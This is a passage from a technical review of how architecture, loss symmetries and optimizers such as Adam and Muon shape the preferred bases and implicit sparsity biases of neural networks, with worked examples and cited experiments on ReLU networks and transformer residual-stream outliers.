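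Similarly, Vardi reports that when a fully connected linear network with one output is trained for classification, all its weight matrices except the last approach rank one. Each hidden layer's activations then lie along a single line. That line need not align with any neuron's axis, because rotating the hidden layer and applying the opposite rotation to the next matrix changes neither the function nor the sum of squared parameters.

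### Symmetries of the loss

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) explains both kinds of sparsity through symmetries of the loss. A mirror is a flat surface in parameter space such that reflecting the parameters across it leaves the loss on every example unchanged. This symmetry makes the slope of the loss across the mirror zero at the mirror, so gradient descent that lands exactly on the mirror never leaves it.

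Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared parameters, pulls training toward the mirror. A point off the mirror has the same loss as its reflection, and the point midway between them lies on the mirror and has a smaller sum of squares. Ziyin proves that, for strong enough weight decay, every minimum of the penalized loss lies on the mirror.

The structure that results depends on which reflections leave the loss unchanged. If a weight is a product uv, multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing v by the same number doesn't change the loss. This rescaling symmetry includes multiplying by −1, which flips both signs, so the loss is symmetric about u = v = 0, where the weight is zero. A diagonal network has one such symmetry for each input coordinate, so it loses weights coordinate by coordinate. If the loss depends on a matrix W only up to rotation, reflections in every direction leave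 it unchanged. Training can then remove any direction from W, and the result is low rank with no preferred axes.

Random batches can have the same effect as weight decay. Near a mirror, each step multiplies the parameters' distance from it by 1 − λξ, where λ is the step size and ξ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. Suppose ξ is 1 on half of the batches and −1.2 on the other half. The average curvature is −0.1, so gradient descent on the full data moves the parameters away from the mirror. But with random batches and λ = 0.5, one batch of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so the parameters collapse onto the mirror. With λ = 0.1, the product is 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008, so they move away.

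Ziyin's experiments are consistent with this. Linear regression on noisy data became sparse at large step sizes when each weight was a product of two parameters, but ordinary linear regression did not become sparse at any step size. In a 200-dimensional matrix factorization, noisier gradients led to lower rank, and the effect disappeared when a residual connection broke the rotation symmetry.

Symmetry alone does not guarantee sparsity, though. A diagonal network has the same rescaling symmetry whether its initial weights are large or small, but when they are large, gradient flow finds the L2 solution. Ziyin's theorem requires weight decay or noise above some threshold, and it shows which weights can vanish together without predicting which ones will.

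It also covers a symmetry between hidden neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged, and the mirror of this swap is the set of parameters where the two neurons are identical. In an image classifier trained with weight decay, Ziyin found blocks of neurons in the next-to-last layer with strongly correlated activations, which were rare without weight decay. This symmetry favors duplicate neurons, but not necessarily neurons that each respond to one feature.

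### Choosing the basis in advance

If the wiring determines the basis, a designer can choose the basis by choosing the wiring. Yun and colleagues point out that, for classification, a designer who wants a solution that is sparse after some linear transformation can build a network that is diagonal in the transformed coordinates.

Aladrah and colleagues derive a similar recipe by analyzing noise in training. They model stochastic gradient descent as gradient descent plus random noise of equal strength in every direction, and study the long-run distribution of the parameters. When a weight is a product uv, all pairs with the same product lie on a curve and compute the same function. Treating each curve as a single weight w gives a distribution over weights, as if the loss contained an extra penalty proportional to log |w|. This penalty gets steeper as a weight approaches zero, so it favors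 sparsity more sharply than the L1 norm, and its strength is proportional to the noise. To make a vector w sparse in other coordinates, they choose a transformation A and write each entry of Aw as a product of two parameters.

In one test, the target was a signal made of 3 waves out of 64 possible ones, and the training data were 32 noisy measurements. The factored model isolated the three waves, while a model that learned the 64 strengths directly fitted the data with many spurious waves. In another test, the target was a piecewise-constant signal of 200 values, so the quantity to make sparse was the jump between consecutive values. From 60 noisy measurements, the factored model reached a test error of 0.08, against 1.39 for the direct model. Both problems were small, and much of the factored model's success came from the designer already knowing the right coordinates.

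The two accounts differ on noise. Ziyin recommends adding independent noise to the gradients to keep parameters from collapsing onto a mirror, because the noise can push them off it. Aladrah and colleagues assume the same kind of noise and derive a bias toward sparsity from it. Both can be right if the noise concentrates weights near zero without ever holding them there. Ziyin also derives low rank from rotation symmetry, whereas Aladrah and colleagues argue that rotations create no preference and derive low rank from the symmetry of rescaling the columns of the two factors.

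### Why a fully connected first layer has no preferred input axes

Ng's observation that ordinary multilayer networks are rotationally invariant extends well beyond linear models. *The downside of rotation invariance in neural net training* (2024) gives an argument that covers any network whose first layer is fully connected. Such a network computes f(w₁·x, …, wₕ·x, θ), where w₁ to wₕ are the incoming weights of the first-layer units and θ stands for all later parameters, so the later layers depend on the input only through these dot products.

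Suppose one training run uses the inputs x. A second run uses the rotated inputs Ux, starts each first-layer weight vector at Uwᵢ, and starts θ at the same values as the first run.

1. Rotations preserve dot products, so Uwᵢ·Ux = wᵢ·x. Every unit has the same value in both runs, and so do the predictions and errors.
2. The gradient for wᵢ is the input times a number that depends only on the dot products and θ. In the second run it is Ux times the same number, which is the first run's gradient rotated by U. The gradients for θ are identical.
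3. After a step of size η, the second run's weights are Uwᵢ − ηUgᵢ = U(wᵢ − ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is the first run's gradient. They are again the rotated copy of the first run's weights, so step 1 applies again, and so on to the end of training.
4. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians of equal variance, Uwᵢ is as likely a starting point as wᵢ.

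A network trained on rotated data therefore has the same distribution of predictions as one trained on the original data. This holds for any depth and any activation functions, and it also holds with weight decay, because weight decay shrinks all the coordinates of a weight vector by the same factor. The argument fails at step 1 for the diagonal network, because each parameter multiplies a single coordinate, and no setting of these parameters can compensate for a general rotation.

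This also explains the L2 norm in the first row of the table. Length is the only property of a single vector that every rotation preserves, so if the bias of a fully connected linear network with one output is a norm on its weight vector, that norm must be a multiple of the L2 norm. For a matrix, rotating the inputs and outputs preserves all the singular values, which allows a bias toward low rank.

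The preferred basis depends on the optimizer as well as the architecture. *The downside of rotation invariance in neural net training* notes that natural gradient descent, which is designed to be insensitive to how a model is parameterized, is rotation invariant even on a diagonal network. In contrast, a single linear neuron favors sparse weights if each update multiplies a weight by a factor instead of adding to it, as gradient flow does to the parameters of a two-layer diagonal network. Adam, which is used to train many large models, also breaks step 3 because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately.

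### What this costs on sparse targets

Equivariance is a disadvantage when the correct answer is sparse in the given coordinates. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) gives an extreme case. The inputs are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and the target is one of the columns. "Spindly" refers to the diagonal design.

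With four inputs, the rows are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Let the target be the second column, and train on the first three rows, whose labels are 1, −1 and 1. The L2 solution is (0.25, 0.75, −0.25, 0.25), which fits all three examples but predicts 0 for the fourth row instead of −1. The L1 solution is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is correct on all four rows. The L2 solution is always a linear combination of the training rows, and all the other rows are perpendicular to those, so it predicts 0 for them.

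The same difficulty affects every fully connected network whose initialization is rotation-invariant. After training on k of the d rows, the expected squared error on a random row is essentially at least 1 − k/d, regardless of how many layers follow the first. Memorizing the k rows and predicting 0 elsewhere gives an error of exactly 1 − k/d. With 1,024 inputs, the error after 512 examples is still at least about one half.

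That bound becomes empty once there are as many examples as inputs, which is the usual situation in practice. *The downside of rotation invariance in neural net training* extends the result to this case by adding noise to the labels. Its proof uses the fact that an equivariant learner has the same average error on every rotated version of a problem, provided that the inputs themselves have no preferred direction. It therefore cannot beat the best possible learner on a problem rotated at random, where the single relevant coordinate becomes an arbitrary direction. If the label is the first of d inputs plus noise of variance σ², and there are md training examples, the excess error is at least

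((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

With 1,000 inputs and noise of variance 1, the minimum error for a rotation-invariant method is about 0.50 after 1,000 examples, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.01 after 100,000. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. For multiplicative updates, the upper bound with d inputs, n examples and noise variance σ² is of order σ² log(d)/n, which is 0.007 at 1,000 examples, up to a constant factor. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar limit for classification. When each training label is a yes or no drawn at random according to the true probability, every rotation-invariant method has an excess error of at least order (d − 1)/n.

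Real inputs have preferred directions, so these bounds do not apply to them directly. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) notes that a rotation-invariant learner, given the correlations between the original pixels, could work out how someone had rotated an image dataset and undo the rotation. Ordinary gradient descent may not do this in practice. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, a standard network and a version with a spindly input layer both reached 85% accuracy, although the spindly one took longer to train. When added pixels of pure noise doubled the number of inputs, the standard network, which is rotation invariant, was worse at ignoring them.

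### Inputs and hidden neurons

Equivariance rules out only a preference for the input axes that comes from the training procedure itself. A network can still learn a function that lies along an input axis if the data favor that direction.

Equivariance to input rotations also concerns only the input axes. In the two runs above, each hidden neuron had the same activation on corresponding examples before and after the rotation, so it would respond to the same feature or mixture of features in both runs. Equivariance is therefore compatible both with a network whose neurons each carry one feature and with one whose neurons all mix several features. Distinguishing these cases requires rotating the hidden layer instead.

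## What singles out a basis in a nonlinear network?

A hidden layer in a fully connected linear network has no special axes, because the next weight matrix can undo any rotation of the layer. An activation function such as the ReLU can make the neuron axes special because it acts on each neuron separately. Some optimizers can too, because they turn gradients into updates separately for each parameter.

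### Which changes of basis commute with the ReLU

Suppose the hidden values are (1, −1). The ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the original values by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The order of the two operations matters, so in general the next weight matrix cannot undo a rotation that comes before the ReLU.

The only changes of basis that commute with ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. To see this, let A be an invertible matrix with ReLU(Az) = A ReLU(z) for every z. If z has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, column i of A must equal its own ReLU, so A has no negative entries. If z also has a −1 in position j, the right side is still column i, but the left side is the ReLU of column i minus column j. The two agree only if column j is zero wherever column i is positive.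 Since A is invertible, each row therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, and these entries lie in different columns.

Reordering changes the neurons' labels and rescaling changes their units, but neither mixes two neurons. In this sense, a ReLU layer has a privileged basis. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis, because it makes little sense to ask whether an axis is interpretable if nothing distinguishes it from other directions. They expect a privileged basis to encourage features to align with its axes, but stress that it does not guarantee this.

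A transformer's elementwise nonlinearities do not single out a basis in its residual stream, because each layer reads from the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the stream and all these matrices together leaves the network's function unchanged, apart from a small effect of the normalization layers.

Nonlinearity alone does not single out the neuron basis. A function that shortens each vector by a factor that varies only with its length is nonlinear, but it commutes with every rotation. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) develops activation functions with this symmetry and treats individual neurons as a consequence of the usual choice of activation function, not as an intrinsic property of networks.

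### Rotating a trained layer

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether later layers can compensate for a rotation in practice. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They then randomly rotated the first layer's values just before the activation function, froze that layer, and retrained all the layers after it. They repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose with each additional rotated layer and was about as high as when the frozen layers had untrained random weights. Rotating a single layer also raised the error significantly, especially deep in the network.

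The rotation does damage because it comes after training. If the same random rotation had been there from the start, gradient descent would have learned equally well, because the preceding weight matrix could have compensated for it, as a first layer compensates for a rotation of the inputs. The axes of a layer are thus interchangeable before training. Training fits the weights to them, and a later rotation destroys the fit. But weights can fit their axes without giving each neuron a single feature. A group of polysemantic neurons would also stop working if the values entering their ReLUs were rotated.

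In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked whether some axes work better than others. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an additional objective that either increased or decreased a layer's alignment with the axes of a reference network. In every layer they tested, networks trained to increase alignment were more accurate than those trained to decrease it, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But the alignment score also depends on what the layer represents as a whole, so the networks trained to decrease it may have lost accuracy for reasons unrelated to the axes.

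If a single basis were best, networks trained from different random starts should all find it, up to the order of the neurons. The order is arbitrary because the initialization determines which neuron takes on which feature when all neurons in a layer can implement the same functions, according to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026). To compare two networks, Brown and colleagues therefore paired their neurons one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation. In image classifiers up to 32 times the standard width, the correlation between paired neurons barely changed with width and stayed far from 1. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

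Earlier work had suggested that wide networks share a basis, because after such a pairing, one can average the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that wide networks also lose less accuracy than narrow ones when averaged with a random network, so the result partly reflects their robustness to noise. They could make two networks agree much better by copying the first two blocks of one into the other, freezing them, and training the rest from a new starting point. The basis that training reaches evidently depends on the starting point and the preceding layers. If training reliably gave each neuron one feature from a common set, the paired neurons should have agreed closely without the copied blocks.

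### Activations gather around the activation function's axes

Brown and colleagues changed the axes of trained networks, whereas Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, changed the axes of the activation function before training. The networks were small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce an image after passing it through a narrow layer. Their activation function applied tanh, an S-shaped curve, along a chosen set of directions, most of which did not line up with the neuron axes. In one example, a layer of 24 neurons had 48 of these directions.

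Bird rotated a cone through every plane spanned by two of the chosen directions and recorded the fraction of activation vectors that fell within about 26 degrees of its center. Before training, few vectors fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the fraction rose and fell as the cone turned, with peaks at the directions along which the tanh acted. When those directions differed from the neuron axes, the activations did not cluster around the neuron axes. The peaks contained around 90% of the data in some planes but almost none in many others, so the activations gathered around only some of the chosen directions.

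The experiment's design makes the activation function the likely cause. Bird used gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes, and left out normalization and regularization. Bird also measured the layer before any activation function acted on it, so the clustering came from the learned weights and not from the shape of the tanh. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) continues this work and describes the favored directions as a frame around which activations can form discrete clusters.

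A vector close to one axis is nearly sparse in that basis, so this is evidence for a bias toward the neuron basis in ordinary networks, where the activation function acts along the neuron axes. The evidence comes from small networks trained on images, though. Bird also notes that clustering across a whole dataset suggests that individual neurons represent individual concepts, but that establishing this requires checking separate categories of input. When Bird checked them, some neurons did respond to single concepts.

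### Why Adam's steps depend on the axes

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient. Each step moves the parameter by the step size η times the first average, divided by the square root of the second plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are consistently small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are consistently large.

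Adam depends on the choice of axes because it squares the gradient entry by entry, as Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Squaring the entries of the gradient (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5). If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step has size η in both coordinates. In rotated axes where the same gradient is (5, 0), the first step is η along the first axis only, which is (0.6η, 0.8η) in the original axes. Gradient descent would step along (3, 4) in either case.

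Reordering the parameters reorders their squared gradients in the same way. Flipping a parameter's sign leaves its squared gradient unchanged and flips its average gradient, so the step flips too. Adam is therefore equivariant under reorderings and sign flips, but not under general rotations.

| Optimizer | How it changes the gradient | Equivariant under rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | multiplies all of it by one number | yes |
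| Scalar-Adam | divides all of it by one number, computed from the average squared entry | yes |
| Muon | sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient matrix to 1 | yes |
| Adam | divides each entry by its own typical size | no |

Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, changes only the singular values of the matrix it turns into an update, and rotations don't affect singular values. Singh proves a general rule for optimizers that use only the current gradient matrix G. Suppose the columns of a weight matrix U can be rotated without changing the function, and G is the gradient for U. Then an update is equivariant, meaning it rotates along with U, exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is some function that returns a matrix. GGᵀ contains the dot products between the rows of G, which rotation doesn't change. Applying a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of G never gives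 an update of this form.

### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

The residual stream is a good place to look for the optimizer's influence, because no activation function acts on it. Tim Dettmers had observed that a few of its coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features lay in arbitrary directions, a feature of size s would contribute about s/√d to each of the stream's d coordinates, and none of them should stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer.

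They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. A vector of 1,280 coordinates with a single nonzero entry has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The coordinates of a random direction in high dimensions follow a bell curve almost exactly, so if the model had no preferred axes, the kurtosis of its activations should be about 3. It was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis of 3 would not rule out a privileged basis, because it can also occur in one if the features themselves follow a bell curve.

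Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then eliminated possible causes. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it, treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. But the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that has no preferred axes. Another possible cause was rounding error, since computers add numbers of very different sizes imprecisely, and keeping those numbers in separate coordinates might reduce the error. But rotating a finished model hardly changed its loss.

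Their most informative experiment trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers computed. In another model, every read and every write had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly vanished everywhere. Both models performed as well as the original. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the weights are stored, build up when many layers share those axes, and are not necessary for good performance. Adam also works along those axes, so the researchers tentatively attributed the outliers to it.

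Later experiments replaced Adam. One replication trained a language model with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near zero under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026) reviews this and related evidence and attributes the extreme magnitudes mainly to the optimizer.

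Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, obtained a similar result with models based on GPT-2. The kurtosis was 140 under Adam, 70 under RMSProp (which averages only the squared gradients), and about 3 under gradient descent. The model trained with gradient descent also predicted text less well, so the comparison alone could not show whether the difference came from the axes Adam uses or from how fast it trains. They then built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients into a different basis before computing Adam's averages. It removed the outliers without reducing performance.

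Kaul and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, the same coordinates had outliers whatever the input text. They hypothesize that these coordinates are artifacts of the optimizer and don't represent any meaningful feature of the input. If so, an axis can stand out sharply without carrying a feature, and a privileged basis in the stream is little evidence that its coordinates are interpretable.

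Adam is not the only cause, however. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that large differences between the step sizes of individual parameters are important. But in models with 1.2 billion parameters, still trained using Adam with weight decay, removing the normalization layers and making other changes to keep training stable cut a related measure of kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude at some points in training. Both designs predicted text equally well. Changing the type of normalization made no such difference, in agreement with the 2023 study.

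These findings fit together if Adam singles out the axes and normalization encourages large values along them. A normalization that treats all directions alike cannot single out axes by itself. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) suggests that large values might be useful for rescaling. A very large coordinate increases the size of the whole vector, so dividing by that size shrinks all the other coordinates. When the architecture provided another way to rescale, models trained with Adam had much smaller activations.

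The evidence on Muon is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared language models optimized with Muon and Adam on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and nearly equal on the other two. An equivariant optimizer neither creates a preference for the axes nor tends to remove an existing one.

### Hidden axes that only the optimizer can distinguish

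Adam's basis dependence may cause outliers. It also means that rotating a hidden layer can lead Adam to a different solution, even if the rotation doesn't change the function. Suppose a model learns a matrix W as a product UVᵀ. Each column of U and the matching column of V together act like a hidden neuron with no activation function. Multiplying U and V on the right by the same rotation matrix mixes these neurons but leaves W, and hence the loss, unchanged.

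Singh compared nine optimizers on this model. The task was to reconstruct a 40-by-40 matrix of rank three from about 460 random measurements, which infinitely many other matrices also fit perfectly. Four of the optimizers were equivariant: gradient descent, scalar-Adam, Muon and Shampoo, which rescales the gradient with whole matrices. Their relative error was at most 0.313 in any of three runs. The other five, including Adam, compute steps coordinate by coordinate, and their error was at least 0.337. Adam's error was about 0.57, and the effective rank of its solution, a measure of how many singular values matter, was 14.5. Scalar-Adam's error was 0.20, and its solution's effective rank was 5.4.

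Most of the gap in error between Adam and scalar-Adam does not come from the dependence on axes. Adam also gives larger relative steps to weak directions, which disrupts gradient descent's tendency to learn strong directions before weak ones. To separate the two effects, Singh tested a version of Adam that shares one divisor across each row of a factor, which restores equivariance but keeps different step sizes for different rows. This version closed about 30% of the gap. The grouping also had exceptions. Signum, which uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when the step size decayed slowly enough, and Shampoo with a fixed damping setting did worse than Adam at four of five problem sizes.

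The same freedom exists in a transformer's attention heads, which decide how much each position in a text draws on every other position. A head computes this through the product of two weight matrices, so applying the same rotation to both doesn't change the result. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. In the rotated pairs, both models started as exactly the same function, but one had randomly rotated heads. In the baseline pairs, the models differed only by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed by about 10,000 times as much as those of the baseline pairs, and by the end of training, the products of their head matrices differed by 56%. Under stochastic gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the baseline pairs. Under Muon, the rotated pairs drifted apart later in training, but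 the baseline pairs did so by the same amount, which suggests that rounding error was the cause.

Smaller steps do not make Adam converge to gradient descent's solution. Singh compared the methods on filling in missing entries of images that record many wavelengths, stopping each at the same training loss. As the step size shrank, scalar-Adam's solution moved much closer to gradient descent's, but Adam's solution stopped getting closer at a distance about 500 to 6,000 times that between two gradient descent runs with different step sizes.

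Equivariant optimizers can also differ. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared Muon with gradient descent on deep linear networks. With small initial weights, gradient descent again learned the strong singular directions before the weak ones, but a simplified version of Muon learned them all at the same speed.

One of their tasks connected seven input sources to seven output sources. The same rule applied to all 49 pairings, but training covered only 14. Gradient descent found a hidden layer of approximately rank four, the lowest rank that could express the rule, and generalized to the other pairings. Simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly, but its solution had a higher effective rank and failed on the unseen pairings. Singh found that Muon recovered an exactly low-rank matrix better than gradient descent did, but was worse once more than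 about 4% of the matrix's energy, the sum of its squared entries, lay outside its top three singular directions. The preferences of gradient descent and Muon both concern singular values, so neither singles out individual neurons.

### Tied to the axes but not sparse

Adam has preferred axes, as a diagonal linear network does, but in the cases that theorists understand best, it favors dense solutions rather than sparse ones.

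When Adam trains the earlier two-weight linear model from zero on the input (1, 2) with target 1, each weight's gradient is its input times a number that depends only on the error. Adam divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's past gradients, so the size of the input cancels, apart from the effect of ε. Both weights therefore take identical steps, and the only perfect fit they can reach is (1/3, 1/3), which has the smallest L-infinity norm of any perfect fit.

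| Training procedure | Weights learned from (1, 2) | Weights learned from (2.24, 0), in the original axes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Diagonal linear network, very small start | (0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Adam | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.2, 0.4) |

The diagonal network and Adam each learn a different function when the input is rotated, so both have a coordinate-aligned bias. But the diagonal network sets a weight to zero, while Adam makes the weights equal. The vectors with a given L-infinity norm form a square whose corners lie on the diagonals, where all coordinates have the same absolute value, whereas the corners of the L1 square lie on the axes. Muon, like gradient descent, finds (0.2, 0.4) in this example if its steps shrink over time. The gradient here has a single row and therefore one singular value, so Muon changes its length but not its direction.

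*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) cites a proof that Adam with suitable step sizes converges to the classifier with the largest L-infinity margin when a linear model can separate the classes. Gradient descent finds the L2 maximum-margin direction, which is defined the same way but with the L2 norm.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to some nonlinear networks, under technical assumptions. It also covers training the weight matrices with Muon and the remaining parameters with Adam, in which case the L-infinity norm applies to Adam's parameters and the largest singular value to Muon's matrices. Removing a neuron does not lower an L-infinity norm over all the parameters if the largest parameter is elsewhere, whereas the penalty associated with gradient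 descent in ReLU networks adds up over neurons. These theorems concern the late stage of classification training and do not predict the outliers in the residual stream.

DePavia and colleagues show how much the axes can matter in a nonlinear network. Their data are points in the plane, with one class in a single cluster on the left and the other in two clusters on the right, one above the other, so the best boundary between the classes is bent. Earlier work had proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary under gradient descent, but a bent one, closer to the best possible, under SignGD. SignGD is a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Adam behaved similarly in experiments, so it seemed to favor richer functions than gradient descent does.

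DePavia and colleagues then rotated the data by π/32, or about 5.6 degrees. Adam and SignGD now learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data, whereas Adam's moved to the line x₁ = −x₂, about 39 degrees away.

The signs of the gradients explain this. The original data are symmetric about the horizontal axis, so mirror-image neurons have second-coordinate gradients of opposite sign. SignGD therefore moves them in different directions, and the boundary can bend. The rotation shifts part of the large horizontal difference between the classes onto the second coordinate. If this part is large enough compared with the noise, both gradient coordinates have the same sign for every neuron. SignGD then moves every neuron along the same diagonal, however much the two coordinates differ in size.

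The theorem states that, for any rotation angle up to 45 degrees, there are clusters of this kind for which all the neurons' weight vectors converge to the direction (1, 1) or its opposite. The clusters in the experiment meet its conditions at 45 degrees, where the boundary is the same as gradient descent's, but not at 5.6 degrees. The reversal at the smaller angle is therefore an experimental finding. The reversal also occurred when DePavia and colleagues trained all the parameters and added bias terms. They restored the bent boundary at every angle by first rotating the parameters into axes computed from the network's own gradients, although this worked well only with an ε of 3, far above the usual 10⁻⁸.

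In the original axes, (1, 1) weights both inputs equally. The optimizer thus sets the direction of the neurons' weights relative to the coordinate axes, but at 45 degrees to them, as far from both axes as a direction in the plane can be.

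## Does the same bias in ReLU networks favor neurons with one meaning?

When a diagonal linear network starts with small weights, gradient descent finds a solution that uses few inputs. Two-layer ReLU networks have a closely related bias toward solutions that use few hidden neurons, or more exactly, few directions of incoming weights. But each of those neurons can still respond to several unrelated things.

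### An L1 norm over neurons

A two-layer ReLU network with one output computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x),

where wⱼ is the vector of neuron j's incoming weights and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. Each neuron has its own rescaling symmetry, as each input does in a diagonal network, except that the ReLU allows only positive factors.

Suppose training adds a penalty of half the sum of squared weights. Neuron j then contributes (aⱼ² + |wⱼ|²)/2 to the penalty, where |wⱼ| is the length of wⱼ. As with the two factors of a diagonal weight, this contribution is smallest for a given product |aⱼ||wⱼ| when |aⱼ| and |wⱼ| are equal, and the total penalty is then Σⱼ |aⱼ||wⱼ|.

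To see that this is an L1 norm, divide each wⱼ by its length, which gives a unit vector θⱼ, and collect the sizes in one coefficient cⱼ = aⱼ|wⱼ|. Then

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ ReLU(θⱼ·x), at a cost of Σⱼ |cⱼ|.

The network is now a linear model with a lasso penalty on its coefficients, and its inputs are ReLU functions, one for every possible direction θ. The variation norm of a function is the smallest penalty among networks of any width that compute it.

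Because the ReLU singles out the neuron axes, this L1 norm is tied to the neuron basis. But it depends on wⱼ only through its length. A neuron that reads a single input adds as much to the norm as one that reads a hundred inputs with an equally long weight vector. Splitting a neuron into two copies with half the coefficient each doesn't change the norm either, so a network with a small norm can have many active neurons as long as their weight vectors point in only a few directions.

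### When training follows the norm without a penalty

Gradient flow keeps aⱼ² − |wⱼ|² constant for every neuron. If the weights start near zero, |aⱼ| and |wⱼ| stay nearly equal throughout training, so each neuron stays close to the scaling that minimizes aⱼ² + |wⱼ|² without changing its output. Whether training also minimizes the sum of this quantity over all neurons depends on the loss.

In classification with the logistic loss, training favors a small sum of squared parameters, as in linear networks. Vardi reports that the result about stationary points holds for all homogeneous networks, provided that gradient flow makes the loss small enough. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. For a two-layer ReLU network, the minimum sum of squared parameters is twice the smallest L1 norm over neurons.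 But a stationary point may not even be a local minimum. The result also excludes networks with residual connections, which language models have, because they are not homogeneous.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that if a very wide two-layer network starts with neurons pointing in every direction and its training converges, the resulting classifier has the largest margin of any function with the same variation norm. They could not prove that training converges. The theorem also requires a differentiable activation function, such as the square of the ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU, they give only a partial result, under an assumption they consider too strong.

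Their experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons agree with the theory. On points in the plane, training both layers gave class boundaries made of straight pieces, which are typical of a function built from few neurons. When they froze the incoming weights at random values and trained only the outgoing ones, the boundaries were smooth. A network with frozen incoming weights is a linear model, so gradient descent minimizes an L2 norm over the neurons and spreads the function across all of them.

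Chizat and Bach also analyzed an intermediate case, where each neuron keeps its initial direction and training changes only its size. Its output is then proportional to the square of that size, so the model is a diagonal network with neurons in place of inputs, and it finds the L1 solution. When they started the ReLU network with very large weights, it first approached the classifier that a linear approximation of the network would find, and only later reached the variation-norm solution.

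In regression with the squared loss, no such formula covers all cases. The proof is due to Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, who trained a single ReLU neuron from zero on three examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 0 |

To fit the first two examples, the first two weights must be 5 and −1. The third weight can be anything up to 1, because the neuron is then inactive on the third input and correctly outputs 0. The shortest weight vector that fits all three examples is (5, −1, 0), but gradient flow doesn't reach it. Early in training, the second weight rises above zero and activates the neuron on the third input. The output there is too high, so the third weight falls. Later the second weight turns negative, the neuron becomes inactive on that input, and the third weight stops changing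 at a value between −0.12 and −0.10.

Replacing the third input with (0, 5, 5) leaves the set of perfect fits unchanged, but the third weight now stops between −0.22 and −0.20. If both results minimize the same function of the weights over these fits, that function must have the same value at both points. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to show that the function must be constant everywhere except at zero. For a network with one hidden neuron and a trainable outgoing weight, such a function can express only the balance between the two layers. So no single function of the parameters can describe a bias toward small norms or sparsity in all two-layer ReLU networks trained on the squared loss.

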